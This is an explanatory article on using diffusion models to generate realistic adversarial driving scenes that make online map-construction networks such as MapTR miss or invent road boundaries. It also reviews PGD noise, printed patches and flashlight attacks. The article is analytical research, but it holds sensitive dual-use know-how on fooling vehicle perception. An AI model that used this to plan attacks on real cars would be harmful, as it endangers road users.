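# Diffusion models as a source of realistic adversarial scenes for perception systems

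## What is a realistic adversarial scene?

In an automated car that steers by camera, the perception system is the software that turns images into a description of the car's surroundings, including where the lanes run, where the road ends and who else is on it. It consists largely of neural networks, which can fail on inputs that no test drive included. Researchers therefore construct inputs to make it fail. A realistic adversarial scene is a constructed input that looks like something a car's cameras could have recorded. The lanes and kerbs stay where they were in the original recording, but the perception system detects a different road layout.

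Researchers have recently used diffusion models, image generators that produce a picture by removing noise step by step, to find such scenes. A diffusion model trained on driving footage can re-render one recorded street many times, with a new shadow in one version and wet asphalt in another. Researchers can then search these variants for one that makes the perception system fail. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents MIRAGE, the most elaborate search of this kind, which targets the part of perception that maps the road.

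### From camera images to a map

Perception covers moving objects, such as cars and pedestrians, and the road itself. For the road, developers have traditionally used high-definition maps that specialists prepare and annotate in advance, but these maps are expensive and go out of date. In online map construction, a network instead predicts the lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings from the car's own cameras while the car drives. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists Mobileye, XPeng and Li Auto among the companies that have adopted the technique.

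The network outputs a short list of shapes seen from above. It represents a lane divider or road boundary as a polyline, a chain of points joined by straight segments, and a crossing as a closed polygon. Each shape has a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Dividers, boundaries and crossings are the three classes that researchers use most, according to *PseudoMapTrainer* (2025). Downstream software keeps only the shapes whose confidence exceeds a threshold, which Wang and colleagues set at 0.3. At that threshold, a drop in confidence from 0.35 to 0.25 removes a kerb from the map, even though the network still outputs its shape.

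According to the survey *From Static to Dynamic* (2025), early methods labelled the cells of a top-down grid rather than producing lines. One of them, HDMapNet, needed a further hand-written procedure to group the labelled cells into map elements. VectorMapNet then predicted polylines directly, one after another. MapTR predicts them all in a single step. *MapGCLR* (2026) attributes this difference to how MapTR organises its queries, the slots that the network fills with map elements.

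MapTR is the usual victim model, meaning the perception model that an attack tries to make fail. *MapTR* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) takes six camera images that cover the full circle around the car. It extracts features from each image and projects them onto a single grid of the ground, 30 metres wide and 60 metres long. A decoder then fills a fixed number of slots, more than a typical scene needs. Each slot outputs class scores and a set of points, and surplus slots are trained to output "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each annotated element with the predicted element that fits it best, and the loss function penalizes wrong classes, misplaced points and segments that run in the wrong direction. Because a divider has no natural starting end and a crossing has no natural first corner, training accepts any order of points that describes the same shape.

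Liao and colleagues score the result by average precision (AP). A predicted shape counts as correct if its average distance to an annotated shape is below a limit, and they average the score over limits of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres. On nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes of about 20 seconds each, MapTR-tiny reached a mean AP of 58.7% across the three classes after long training. That was far better than its predecessors in 2022, but the model still misses or misplaces many lines on unaltered images, so the effect of any attack needs to be measured against those errors.

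The planner, the module that chooses the car's path, treats the predicted lines as the limits of where the car may go. It may route the car across a real boundary that is missing from the map, or make the car brake or swerve for a boundary that does not exist. Wang and colleagues designed attacks to cause these two map errors, which they call boundary removal and boundary injection.

### Noise and patches

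An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a network gives a wrong answer. In their survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) write the altered image as x + δ, where x is the original and δ the change. The attacker looks for the δ that changes the network's output most while keeping the size of δ within a bound ε. When ε limits the change to any single pixel, it acts as a pixel budget. Their example is a photograph of a robin, which an image classifier recognised with 98.23% confidence. After changes of at most 4/255 of the brightness range per pixel, too small for a person to notice, the classifier assigned the picture to another category.

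The standard way to find δ is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker first writes down a loss, a number that falls as the attack succeeds; for boundary removal it could be the average confidence of the predicted boundaries. Each round then has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient, which tells for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it would lower the loss.
2. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount η in the helpful direction.
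3. Clip any pixel that has strayed beyond the budget back to its limit.

Each round replaces δ with clip(δ − η · sign(∇L), −ε, ε), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. After tens of rounds, the tiny changes add up to a large effect on the output. The attacker needs white-box access, meaning knowledge of the victim model's weights, to compute the gradient through the model.

An adversarial patch changes only one small region of the image, but it can change that region in any way. The attacker can optimise the pattern with PGD, print it and place it where a camera will record it.

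Both techniques have drawn criticism, including strong criticism from Wang and colleagues. The change that PGD produces looks like fine-grained noise, which ordinary image filters remove. Wang and colleagues attacked MapTR with pixel PGD and then passed the images through JPEG compression, a median filter (which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours) or a purification step that adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model. Depending on the filter, between 54% and 81% of the suppressed detections came back. They propose a rival method, so they have an interest in the comparison. Their noise was also not especially subtle, since their pixel budget of 0.1 is about six times the budget in the robin example if pixel values run from 0 to 1. But whatever the exact figure, an attacker can only add noise to pixels by intercepting the images between the camera and the network,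 and someone with that much access to a car has easier ways to do harm. A failure on noise also doesn't help an engineer work out which streets will cause trouble.

Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of patches, whose patterns also contain sharp artificial detail that filters can detect. The criticism is weaker for patches because a printed board is a real object, and its effect has to survive the camera before it reaches the network, as it did in road tests. But a patch is still conspicuous, and it tests the perception system against something that only an attacker would put there.

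### Failures on and off the manifold

A pixel budget is the wrong constraint for finding failures on ordinary-looking roads. A shadow falling across the kerb changes thousands of pixels by far more than 4/255 but leaves the road the same. An unrestricted adversarial example has no pixel budget and only has to leave the correct answer unchanged. For online map construction, the correct answer is the road topology, meaning which lanes, boundaries and crossings exist and how they connect, regardless of how they look.

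A change of 4/255 per pixel cannot plausibly move a kerb, so the original annotation automatically stays valid under a small perturbation budget. Without that budget, a variant may show a road with one fewer lane, and a network that reports one fewer lane is then correct. Somebody therefore has to check whether the original annotation still fits the variant.

The images must also be realistic, and researchers use the idea of a manifold to keep them so. Six camera images at the resolution that Wang and colleagues use, 424 by 800 pixels in three colours, amount to about six million numbers. Almost any six million numbers picked at random would look like static. The combinations that look like a street fill only a thin region in the space of all images, and this region is the manifold. Moving along it changes the scene in ways we can name, such as a lower sun, wet asphalt or a tar seam along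 the lane. Adding noise moves the images off the manifold, so that no camera on a street would produce them, even when the eye can't see the difference.

Off-manifold failures involve inputs that were absent from the network's training data and will rarely occur unless someone attacks it, while on-manifold failures are ordinary mistakes on plausible road scenes that nobody had found yet. The two need different remedies. Filters are built on the assumption that the attacker's signal is statistically unlike a natural image, as Wang and colleagues point out. If the image that causes the failure is itself natural, a filter has nothing to remove, and the developer has to improve the model or its training data.

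In practice, it is hard to tell whether an image lies on the manifold because nobody can define the manifold exactly. A generator learns an approximation of it from footage, and an image that looks right may still contain artifacts that no camera would produce. Adversarial patches are also hard to classify, since a camera can photograph one but everyday driving footage is unlikely to contain one.

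### From odd lane markings to a roadside patch

Researchers searched generators for images that cause failures before they applied the idea to road scenes. In 2018 Yang Song and colleagues published *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. They trained a generative adversarial network, an earlier type of image generator, and searched its latent codes, the compressed arrays of numbers from which it renders pictures, for images that people would put in one class and a classifier in another. Their images were small, showing digits and faces for instance, and the generator was far from able to produce a driving scene with six matching camera views.

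Security testing gave evidence that real roads could cause similar errors. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported that it had misled the lane detection in Tesla's Autopilot with irregularly shaped lane markings. Wang and colleagues describe these changes as heuristic and conclude that alterations a person could name, such as a serrated line, can be enough to cause errors. There was no systematic way to find such alterations. In 2021 Sato and colleagues used optimisation to design dirty-road patches, which are printed to resemble dirt and disturb automated lane centring. Other groups tried shadows and phantom lanes projected at night. Lou and colleagues, who review this work, object that anything placed on the road may break traffic law and is easy to remove, and that shadows depend on the weather and time of day.

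All these attacks concerned lane detection, which usually works from a single forward image. Lou and colleagues turned to online map construction, which by their account nobody had attacked physically before. They started from a weakness in the models, which tend to draw asymmetric road boundaries as symmetric. They took 100 nuScenes scenes in which the left and right boundaries mirror each other and 100 in which one boundary turns away, as at a fork or a merge. With no attack, MapTR drew 31 of the asymmetric scenes as symmetric according to their table, or 35 according to their text. For VectorMapNet the table gives 60. The opposite mistake was rarer, with 19 cases for MapTR and 7 for VectorMapNet. Lou and colleagues attribute the bias partly to the decoder, in which map elements influence one another, so that a turning kerb with weak visual evidence takes its shape from the straight kerb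 opposite.

Their attack weakens that evidence by placing a single board of 3 by 2 metres, or a single strong flashlight, beside the road. A scoring rule gives higher scores to positions close to the car and in line with the point where the boundaries diverge. PGD then optimises the board's printed pattern with white-box access to the model, whereas the flashlight attack only needs to query it. One version of the attack straightens the road in the predicted map, so a turn disappears. The other makes the predicted boundary bend too early, so the planned path may cut across the real kerb.

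Lou and colleagues tested both versions on 100 asymmetric frames. The table below shows boundary AP and unreachable goals (frames in which the planner finds no route to at least one goal) for the straightening attack, and unsafe paths (those that cross a real road boundary) for the early-turn attack. Random positions had the same limit of 400 model queries as optimised ones.

| Condition | Boundary AP (%) | Unreachable goals (%) | Unsafe paths (%) |
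|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 48.9 | 27 | 10 |
| Patch, random positions | 44.7 | 33 | 11 |
| Patch, optimised | 39.0 | 44 | 21 |
| Flashlight, random positions | 43.3 | 34 | 22 |
| Flashlight, optimised | 39.9 | 44 | 27 |

The optimised patch clearly does more than a patch at random positions. For the flashlight, most of the rise in unsafe paths (12 of 17 points) occurs without optimised placement, and the remaining difference is five frames out of 100. The abstract gives the increase in unsafe paths as "by up to 27%", but the table shows an increase of 17 points, to 27%. The frames were also selected, as the method classed 407 of the 2,095 usable frames, about a fifth, as asymmetric.

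The effect partly carried over to VectorMapNet, a model that the attack had not used. Boundary AP fell by up to 4.3 points and the rate of unreachable goals rose by up to 15 points, though the rate of unsafe paths hardly changed. Lou and colleagues also used a flashlight or a patch to produce the symmetry error on a test car with six cameras, in five real asymmetric scenes.

The figures without an attack may be the most relevant to realistic scenes. If MapTR already straightens about a third of asymmetric roads on untouched images, some of its failures lie on the manifold, and a search might find more of them without a board beside the road. Wang and colleagues ran such a search, again with MapTR as the victim model and with the patch of Lou and colleagues as a baseline. They looked for semantic attacks, which change a nameable feature of the scene, such as a shadow or a wet surface.

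Much other research on adversarial driving scenes also uses latent diffusion, but it changes how other vehicles move rather than what the cameras record. *AdvDiffuser* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) generates trajectories for surrounding traffic that provoke collisions, with the planner as the stated target. *LD-Scene* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lets a user describe the desired danger in words, which a language model turns into a loss function that steers one vehicle into the planner's car. In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) search over an adversarial vehicle's starting position and destination, because in 30.39% of the opening frames in a large Waymo dataset no other road user is within 10 metres of the car. Their scenes consist of a lane graph and a list of positions, headings, speeds and goals. They contain no images for a perception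 system to misread, so a collision in such a test is attributed to the driving policy, which had the correct road layout.

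## How does a diffusion model define a neighbourhood around one scene?

Wang and colleagues compress a photograph into a latent code, change the code within fixed limits and use a generator to render an image from each changed code. All the images that can result form the latent neighbourhood of the scene. The researchers limit changes to the code rather than to the pixels because a pixel limit would rule out the new shadows and wet surfaces needed in a search for realistic failures.

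### Compressing the photograph

MIRAGE uses MagicDrive, an open-source street-view generator built on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which adds and removes noise in a compressed version of the image rather than in the pixels. The design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). An autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together, compresses the image. The encoder E turns an image x into a latent code z0 = E(x), and the decoder D turns a code back into an image.

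The code is still a grid, with four numbers at each position. The encoder divides the image's height and width by the same factor, which is 8 in Stable Diffusion 1.5. An image of 424 by 800 pixels in three colours has 1,017,600 values, and its code has 53 × 100 × 4 = 21,200, one forty-eighth as many. Each set of four numbers represents a block of 8 by 8 pixels, although the decoder also uses neighbouring positions to render the block. Changing the lower part of a front camera's code mostly alters the road surface, and changing the part near the top mostly alters the sky.

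Three terms in the training loss shape the autoencoder. A perceptual loss compares the features that a separate network extracts from the original and the reconstruction. An adversarial loss penalizes reconstructed patches that a discriminator network can tell apart from real ones. A slight penalty pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution, which keeps their values from spreading arbitrarily far. No term requires nearby codes to decode to the same scene.

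### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples to which the training procedure has added it. The procedure takes the code z0 of a training image and draws an array n of the same size, filled with independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. It then mixes the two:

z_t = a_t · z0 + b_t · n, where a_t² + b_t² = 1

The step t runs from 0 to a maximum T, commonly 1,000. As t rises, a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 and b_t rises accordingly, so the code gradually disappears under the noise. The values of a_t and b_t for all steps form the noise schedule.

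The denoiser is a network that receives z_t and t and outputs an estimate n̂ of the noise in the mixture. Training minimises the squared difference between n̂ and the true n. In MagicDrive the denoiser also receives a text prompt, a map of the road and the position and angle of the camera. Solving the mixing formula for z0 turns the noise estimate into an estimate of the clean code:

ẑ0 = (z_t − b_t · n̂) / a_t

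This estimate is poor when there is a lot of noise, because many different streets could have produced the same noisy array. A sampler therefore approaches the clean code in stages. It computes ẑ0, adds back a smaller amount of noise and runs the denoiser again.

Early diffusion models drew fresh random noise at every stage, so one starting array could lead to very different pictures. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, removed this randomness. Their sampler, DDIM, reuses the noise that the denoiser has just estimated. To get from step t to a less noisy step u, it computes

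z_u = a_u · ẑ0 + b_u · n̂

With the prompt and the other inputs held fixed, the starting array now determines the picture. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) lists this as a key advantage of DDIM besides its speed. A neighbourhood needs this property because otherwise a latent code would stand for a random collection of images, and nobody could attribute a given change in the picture to a given change in the code.

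DDIM also lets the sampler skip most of the steps. Song and colleagues tested image quality on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images, using FID, a distance between generated and real images (lower is better). DDIM scored 4.04 with 1,000 steps and 6.84 with 20, while the randomised sampler scored 18.36 with 20. Images generated from the same starting array with 20 and with 1,000 steps often shared their main features and differed only in details. Using fewer steps matters for MIRAGE because it sends gradients back through the denoising steps, and hundreds of steps would need far more memory and time.

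### Anchoring the generator to one street

A generator that starts from pure noise renders a street that does not exist. The map given to MagicDrive indicates where the lanes should run, but the starting noise influences everything the map and the prompt leave open, such as the buildings. If MapTR misses a kerb in such an image, the tester has no photograph of the same street in which MapTR found the kerb, and so cannot attribute the failure to a shadow or a wet surface. The search therefore needs to be based on a recorded scene.

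One way to get an anchor is to run DDIM in reverse, which researchers call inversion. Because the sampler contains no randomness, its formula can also be run from the clean code of a photograph towards the noise from which the sampler would have produced it. In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) invert photographs in this way and then alter the resulting noise to fool image classifiers. The inversion is approximate because each step needs the noise estimate for the noisier array it has yet to compute, and uses the estimate for the current array instead. The error shrinks as the steps get smaller. When Song and colleagues inverted CIFAR-10 images and regenerated them, the mean squared error per value, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0065 with 20 steps and 0.0001 with 1,000. The error with 20 steps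 corresponds to a typical discrepancy of about 8% of the brightness range.

The first stage of MIRAGE uses partial diffusion, although Wang and colleagues call it latent inversion and their introduction to diffusion models describes the more complex DDIM procedure. The algorithm encodes each photograph with E, draws one random noise array per camera, independently of the photograph, and mixes this noise with the encoded photograph at an intermediate step. The denoiser then works back from that step.

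Partial diffusion goes back to *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021), which used it to turn rough paintings into photorealistic pictures. The user supplies a guide, such as a bedroom painted in a few coloured strokes. The method adds enough noise to hide the brushwork but not the arrangement of the colours, and the denoiser then fills in realistic detail. The model does not need retraining. The main setting is the point in the noise schedule at which denoising begins, which later work calls strength. At strength 0 the output is the guide itself, and at strength 1 it is a random sample practically independent of the guide.

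Meng and colleagues tested intermediate strengths on stroke paintings. As strength rose, the outputs became more realistic and less faithful to the guide, and values from 0.3 to 0.6 worked well for reasonable guides. They also proved an upper bound on the squared distance between guide and output. This bound grows with the amount of noise and the number of pixels. It limits the total change to a picture, but a narrow lane marking contributes so little to that total that the bound cannot rule out its disappearance.

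MIRAGE uses a nuScenes photograph as its guide. The photograph is already realistic, so a low strength is enough, whereas Meng and colleagues needed more noise to pull a stroke painting towards the manifold. The search then shifts the photograph's code, which may land at a point that no real photograph would produce, and the denoiser pulls the result back towards images like those in its training data. Without the denoiser, the decoder would render the shifted code directly, including any unnatural pattern in it.

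Wang and colleagues set the strength to 0.3, which corresponds to the last 6 of 20 DDIM steps. They report that higher values make vehicles, façades and the sky drift from the original, while lower values allow too little change in the scene. They based this choice on their observations rather than on published measurements, and leave a systematic comparison of strengths to future work.

### The set of reachable images

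These parts combine into one function. Let a and b be the mixing weights at the chosen strength, n the fixed noise array, m the map, p the text prompt and c the camera parameters. For any latent code z, the generator renders

G(z) = D(DDIM(a · z + b · n; m, p, c))

The latent neighbourhood of a scene with code z0 is then

N = { G(z0 + d) : |d_i| ≤ ε for every entry i }

Here d is the shift, an array of the same size as the code, and ε is the largest shift allowed in any entry. MIRAGE uses ε = 0.5. Each camera has its own code, shift and noise array, so for six cameras d has 127,200 entries in total.

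Fixing the noise n means that G produces one image for each code. Wang and colleagues fix it because new noise in every round would change the function being searched. This also narrows the set of images, since a second noise array would render the asphalt and the façades a little differently, and the same shifts would then produce different images. A search that finds no failure with one noise array has therefore not covered every variant that the generator could render at that strength.

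The map, the prompt and the camera parameters stay the same as in the original scene. The fixed map is meant to preserve the road topology, the camera parameters tie each view to its position on the car, and the prompt fixes the general description of the scene. Since only d varies, the set contains no images that the generator could reach only through a different map or description. Wang and colleagues tried shifting the numerical form of the prompt instead of the latent code, but this tended to change the whole picture rather than the road surface.

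The limit applies to each entry separately, so the six cameras can change independently. N therefore includes unrealistic combinations, such as a shadow in the front view that stops at the edge of the front-left view, even though the same piece of road continues there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not enforce consistent changes across views, but observe that the search still tends to produce coherent changes because all six images feed into a single predicted map.

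The centre of the neighbourhood is G(z0), a close rendering of the scene, and the photograph itself is generally not in the set. Even with d = 0, the generator compresses the picture, adds noise and redraws part of it. The redrawing alone could make MapTR miss a faint kerb, so a test has to compare G(z0 + d) with G(z0), as well as with the photograph, to isolate the effect of the shift. The smallest limit Wang and colleagues report results for is 0.08, and their comparison of limits does not include a shift of zero.

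### What happens to a shift of 0.5

Stable Diffusion rescales its codes so that their entries have a standard deviation of roughly 1. A shift of 0.5 is therefore about half a standard deviation, which is not small by the standards of pixel attacks. Strength 0.3 corresponds to step 300 of 1,000. In the standard schedule for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a² is about 0.592 at that step, so a ≈ 0.77 and b ≈ 0.64.

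If an entry of the code is 1.0 and the noise there is −0.4, the denoiser receives 0.77 × 1.0 − 0.64 × 0.4 ≈ 0.51 without a shift and 0.77 × 1.5 − 0.64 × 0.4 ≈ 0.90 with the full shift. The shift has shrunk from 0.5 to about 0.38, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.64, so a denoiser could hardly distinguish the shift from noise in a single entry. But when hundreds of neighbouring entries shift in a coordinated way, the pattern stands out from the noise, and the denoiser can treat it as part of the scene, for example as a darker band across the road.

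The same calculation for other strengths gives the following values.

| Strength | Weight of the code (a) | Weight of the noise (b) | What remains of a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

A higher strength therefore gives the denoiser more to redraw, which moves the centre G(z0) further from the photograph. But it also weakens the shift before the denoiser receives it, so the same ε gives the search less influence over where the redrawing starts. At strength 1, the photograph and the shift both almost vanish, and the noise array determines nearly everything. The weights depend on the schedule, so a strength of 0.3 may redraw more or less of the scene in another diffusion model.

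Rearranging the formula shows that a shift of the code and a change of the noise are interchangeable:

a · (z0 + d) + b · n = a · z0 + b · (n + (a/b) · d)

At strength 0.3, a/b is about 1.2, so shifting an entry of the code by 0.5 has the same effect as shifting its noise value by 0.6. Every image in the neighbourhood is therefore also a rendering of the unshifted photograph with a different noise array, but that array need not resemble a random draw. A random array with 21,200 entries has a length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of about 146, and its length almost never differs from this by more than 3. If every entry of d is at its limit and its pattern is unrelated to n, the length becomes about 170. The denoiser then either treats the shift as plausible scene content or works on an input unlike those in its training.

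Wang and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the finished images. PSNR expresses the average squared pixel difference from a reference image in decibels, and a higher value means a smaller difference. The table shows their figures for boundary removal on three scenes, with no text guiding the search. The last column converts each figure into the root-mean-square change per pixel value.

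| Limit ε on the shift | PSNR (dB) | Typical change (% of brightness range) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 40.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 33.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 22.8 | 7.2 |

Boundary injection changed the images more, with 26.8 dB at a limit of 0.5, or about 4.6%. The paper's table does not identify the reference image. Compression and partial redrawing would normally change an image by more than the 0.9% in the first row, so the reference is probably G(z0) and not the photograph. If so, the figures leave out the change that the generator makes without any shift. They also cover only the images that the search selected, and other images in the same neighbourhood may lie further from the reference.

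### Pixel balls and learned perturbation sets

The set of images within a pixel budget is often called a ball, however distance is measured. For one camera, it has 1,017,600 dimensions. It contains the photograph and every version of it with added static that stays within the budget. A program can check whether an image belongs to the ball by subtracting the photograph and comparing the difference with the budget. The latent neighbourhood has at most 21,200 dimensions, about 2% as many, so it excludes almost all patterns of static. But it can include images that the pixel ball excludes, such as the same street with a new shadow.

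It is harder to check whether an image belongs to the latent neighbourhood N. To check a photograph of the same street in the rain, one has to search for a shift d whose rendering comes close to it. If the search finds none, the photograph may be outside N, or the search may have missed a suitable shift.

In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) turned this kind of check into a test of quality. They study sets of the form S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }, in which a generator g changes an image x according to a short code z. The main difference from MIRAGE is that they train g on pairs of images showing the same content before and after a real change. For lighting, they used about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The code therefore describes what changed between the two images, whereas the latent code in MIRAGE describes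 the entire image.

They require such a set to contain a close approximation of each real changed image, and to give real changes a high probability when the code is drawn at random. For lighting, the best match in the set had a mean squared error of 0.006 on test images, compared with 0.049 for the average random member. To choose ε, they encoded pairs held out from training and took the smallest radius that covered all of them.

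Wong and Kolter allow the set to contain much else. They measure how far its most distant member lies from the real change, but argue that a large distance is not necessarily a defect, because even a set of simple rotations contains images that differ greatly from any one of its members. For attacks, they prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small, because a defender who tests against too small a set will miss real threats. They point out that training controls the average error, not the largest one, and give the example of a function whose average is close to zero but whose spike can be arbitrarily high. We can therefore learn only a limited amount about an attack from the quality of random samples, because an attack deliberately looks for extreme members of the set.

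Wong and Kolter used the learned lighting set to train a network to label the materials in a picture. Under the worst lighting that a search could find within the full radius, the network trained on worst cases from the set reached 35.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for a network trained directly on the photographs. Under ordinary changes of lighting, the network trained directly on the photographs was more accurate, at 45.2% compared with 41.7%.

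MIRAGE has no equivalent of the paired photographs. Wang and colleagues do not test whether their neighbourhood contains a real street after rain or with a real shadow, and they do not derive the limit of 0.5 from measured changes. With photographs of one place on a dry day and a wet day, they could encode the dry scene and search for the shift that best reproduces the wet one. The size of that shift would also show whether 0.5 is too strict or too generous. Gaps in the neighbourhood matter little for an attack that needs only one convincing failure, but they matter for a developer who wants to conclude from an unsuccessful search that the perception system is safe on that street.

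### Why nearby codes should show the same street

Wang and colleagues state that nearby latent codes correspond to the same scene under other plausible conditions, such as different shadows, moisture or surface texture. Their whole method relies on this assumption, which no experiment in the paper tests separately.

It should be roughly true at low strength. The code preserves the picture's spatial arrangement, and most of the code survives the noise at strength 0.3. Jiang and colleagues note that the noisiest steps determine structure and the later ones refine details. MIRAGE runs only the later steps, so large objects should mostly stay where they are. The denoiser has also learned from real streets, where asphalt varies widely in appearance but buildings do not bend. In a related case, Song and colleagues moved gradually from the starting array of one DDIM picture to that of another, and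 the pictures in between changed meaningfully instead of dissolving into noise.

This does not guarantee that every shift within the limit is harmless. The intermediate pictures of Song and colleagues lie on a path between two ordinary samples, but an attack can move in any direction, including the least natural ones. A gradual change can also alter the meaning of a scene, for example by fading a kerb a little with each step until it disappears.

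Contrary to the assumption, Jiang and colleagues report that even slight changes to the inverted noise could produce a picture that no longer matched the original, and that adversarial changes were particularly damaging. To prevent this, they fine-tuned the denoiser on each photograph before the attack. They had a reason to emphasise the problem, since it justified their own method. Their set-up is also more sensitive than MIRAGE's because they alter the noise at the start of the process and let the generator redraw everything. MIRAGE keeps most of the photograph's code and supplies the road map at every step, but it allows a shift of half a standard deviation in every entry.

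## How is the road layout kept unchanged?

A variant can reveal a mapping error only if its road layout still matches the original annotation. If the generator paints over one of two lane dividers and MapTR detects only the other, its output is correct for the altered image but is still scored as a miss.

A search for adversarial scenes is more likely than random generation to alter the road layout. For boundary removal, the search favours any shift that lowers MapTR's confidence in a boundary, and fading the kerb may lower it as much as casting a shadow over the kerb. Wang and colleagues show an example of a generator altering the lane markings when given neither a map nor a text description. Researchers therefore give the generator the map, protect the road's pixels with a mask or supply the outlines of the original image. Some also run a validator, which separately checks that a rendered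 variant still shows the same road.

### Giving the generator a map

A text prompt can describe a street with two lanes, but it cannot specify where the lines run. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, a second network attached to the denoiser to control the layout. Its input is a picture of the desired layout, such as an outline drawing or a segmentation map, which labels every pixel with a class such as "road" or "tree".

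Zhang and colleagues freeze the denoiser's weights, copy its encoder and middle block, and train only the copy. A small network first shrinks the control picture from 512 by 512 pixels to a grid of 64 by 64, the size of the latent code. For a single block, the output becomes

y = F(x) + Z₂( F′( x + Z₁(c) ) )

Here x is the block's input, c the encoded control picture, F the frozen block and F′ its trainable copy. Z₁ and Z₂ are layers whose weights start at zero, so at first y equals F(x) and the generator works as before. As training moves these weights away from zero, the copy adds corrections that depend on the control picture. Zhang and colleagues also replaced half of the prompts with empty text, which forced the copy to get the content from the control picture. The generator learned to follow the control picture abruptly, in one run at about step 6,100.

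The control picture guides the generated image but does not fully determine it. The training loss is the squared error of the noise estimate, and neither training nor sampling compares the finished image with the control picture. Zhang and colleagues tested how closely the images follow it by generating images from the segmentation maps of ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, and running a segmentation network on the results. They measured agreement with the original maps by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two labellings share divided by the area that either covers. The network scored 0.58 on the real photographs, 0.35 on ControlNet's images and 0.31 on images from the best earlier method.

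*MagicDrive* (Gao, Chen et al., 2023) adapts this design to driving scenes. Its map is a grid seen from above, with a yes-or-no layer for each of eight classes, including drivable area, pedestrian crossing, road divider and lane divider. A ControlNet branch feeds the map into the denoiser. A three-dimensional box describes each vehicle, pedestrian or other object, and the generator encodes the box's class and eight corners as a vector that the denoiser uses like a word of the prompt. The generator encodes the camera's position, orientation and lens properties as another such vector. Each camera view can also use features from the views to its left and right, which helps a kerb continue from one image into the next.

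Unlike an ordinary segmentation map, a map seen from above does not line up with the image pixel by pixel. One stretch of divider may appear low in the front view, at the edge of the front-left view and nowhere else. Gao and colleagues include no explicit formula for projecting the map into the camera views and leave the network to learn this from examples. Their map also contains no heights, although a kerb on a rising road appears higher in the image than one on a flat road. They rely on the object boxes to indicate the road's elevation, so the generator has little information about elevation when the street is empty. MIRAGE's algorithm lists the map, the prompt and the camera parameters as inputs, but no object boxes.

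### The width of a painted line

Gao and colleagues define the map as a grid of w by h cells for an area of w by h metres. Taken literally, this definition makes each cell one square metre, whereas a painted lane line is usually 10 to 15 centimetres wide. Even if cells were half a metre wide, a line would fill less than a third of a cell's width. A cell shows that a divider passes through it, but not where the paint is within it. A line at the edge of a one-metre cell is half a metre from the cell's centre, which equals the strictest distance threshold Liao and colleagues used to score MapTR. The grid also has a single class for lane dividers, so it does not distinguish solid lines from dashed ones.

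The eight classes include no separate layer for road boundaries, so the generator has to infer a kerb from where the drivable area ends. Both MIRAGE attacks target the kerb.

Lines are also thin in the camera images. The front camera in nuScenes has a field of view of about 70 degrees, so an image 800 pixels wide covers about 28 metres at a distance of 20 metres. A 12-centimetre line is then between three and four pixels wide. Each position in the latent code represents a block 8 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the line. A shift could therefore fade a distant line while changing only a few positions in the code.

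Gao and colleagues measured how well MagicDrive follows the map by running CVT on the generated images. CVT is a network trained on real photographs to label the road area as seen from above. The table shows CVT's road IoU on the images each generator produced from the annotations of the nuScenes validation scenes.

| Images given to CVT | Size (pixels) | Road IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 224 × 400 | 72.2 |
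| MagicDrive | 224 × 400 | 61.1 |
| MagicDrive | 272 × 736 | 54.2 |
| BEVGen, an earlier generator | 224 × 400 | 50.2 |

They attribute the lower score at the larger size to image cropping. Liu's 2026 review, *3D Layout-Guided Autonomous Driving Scene Generation*, gives 63.2% for DrivingDiffusion, hardly better than MagicDrive. DrivingDiffusion also dates from 2023, so we cannot tell from this figure whether recent generators follow the map more closely. Liu still lists broken roads, and road edges that do not line up between camera views, among the field's open problems.

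These scores are of little use for judging lane lines because they compare areas. A lane line lies inside the road, so a generator could omit every line without changing the area to be labelled. The scores also come from images that started as pure noise, whereas MIRAGE retains much of the photograph's code, which should preserve the layout better. However, MIRAGE optimises its shifts against a mapping network, which may disturb the layout more than the random noise Gao and colleagues used. A layout score for the adversarial variants themselves would be more informative, but Wang and colleagues do not report one.

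Developers can adjust how strongly the map influences the image. In classifier-free guidance, the denoiser estimates the noise once with the conditions (n̂₁) and once without them (n̂₀), and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

n̂ = n̂₀ + β · (n̂₁ − n̂₀)

If both estimates use the map, guidance no longer amplifies its influence. Gao and colleagues found that the road score then kept falling as they raised β. When they gave the second estimate an empty map, the road score rose significantly and vehicle accuracy fell slightly. So the layout depends on a sampling setting as well as on the map.

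### Masks and outlines

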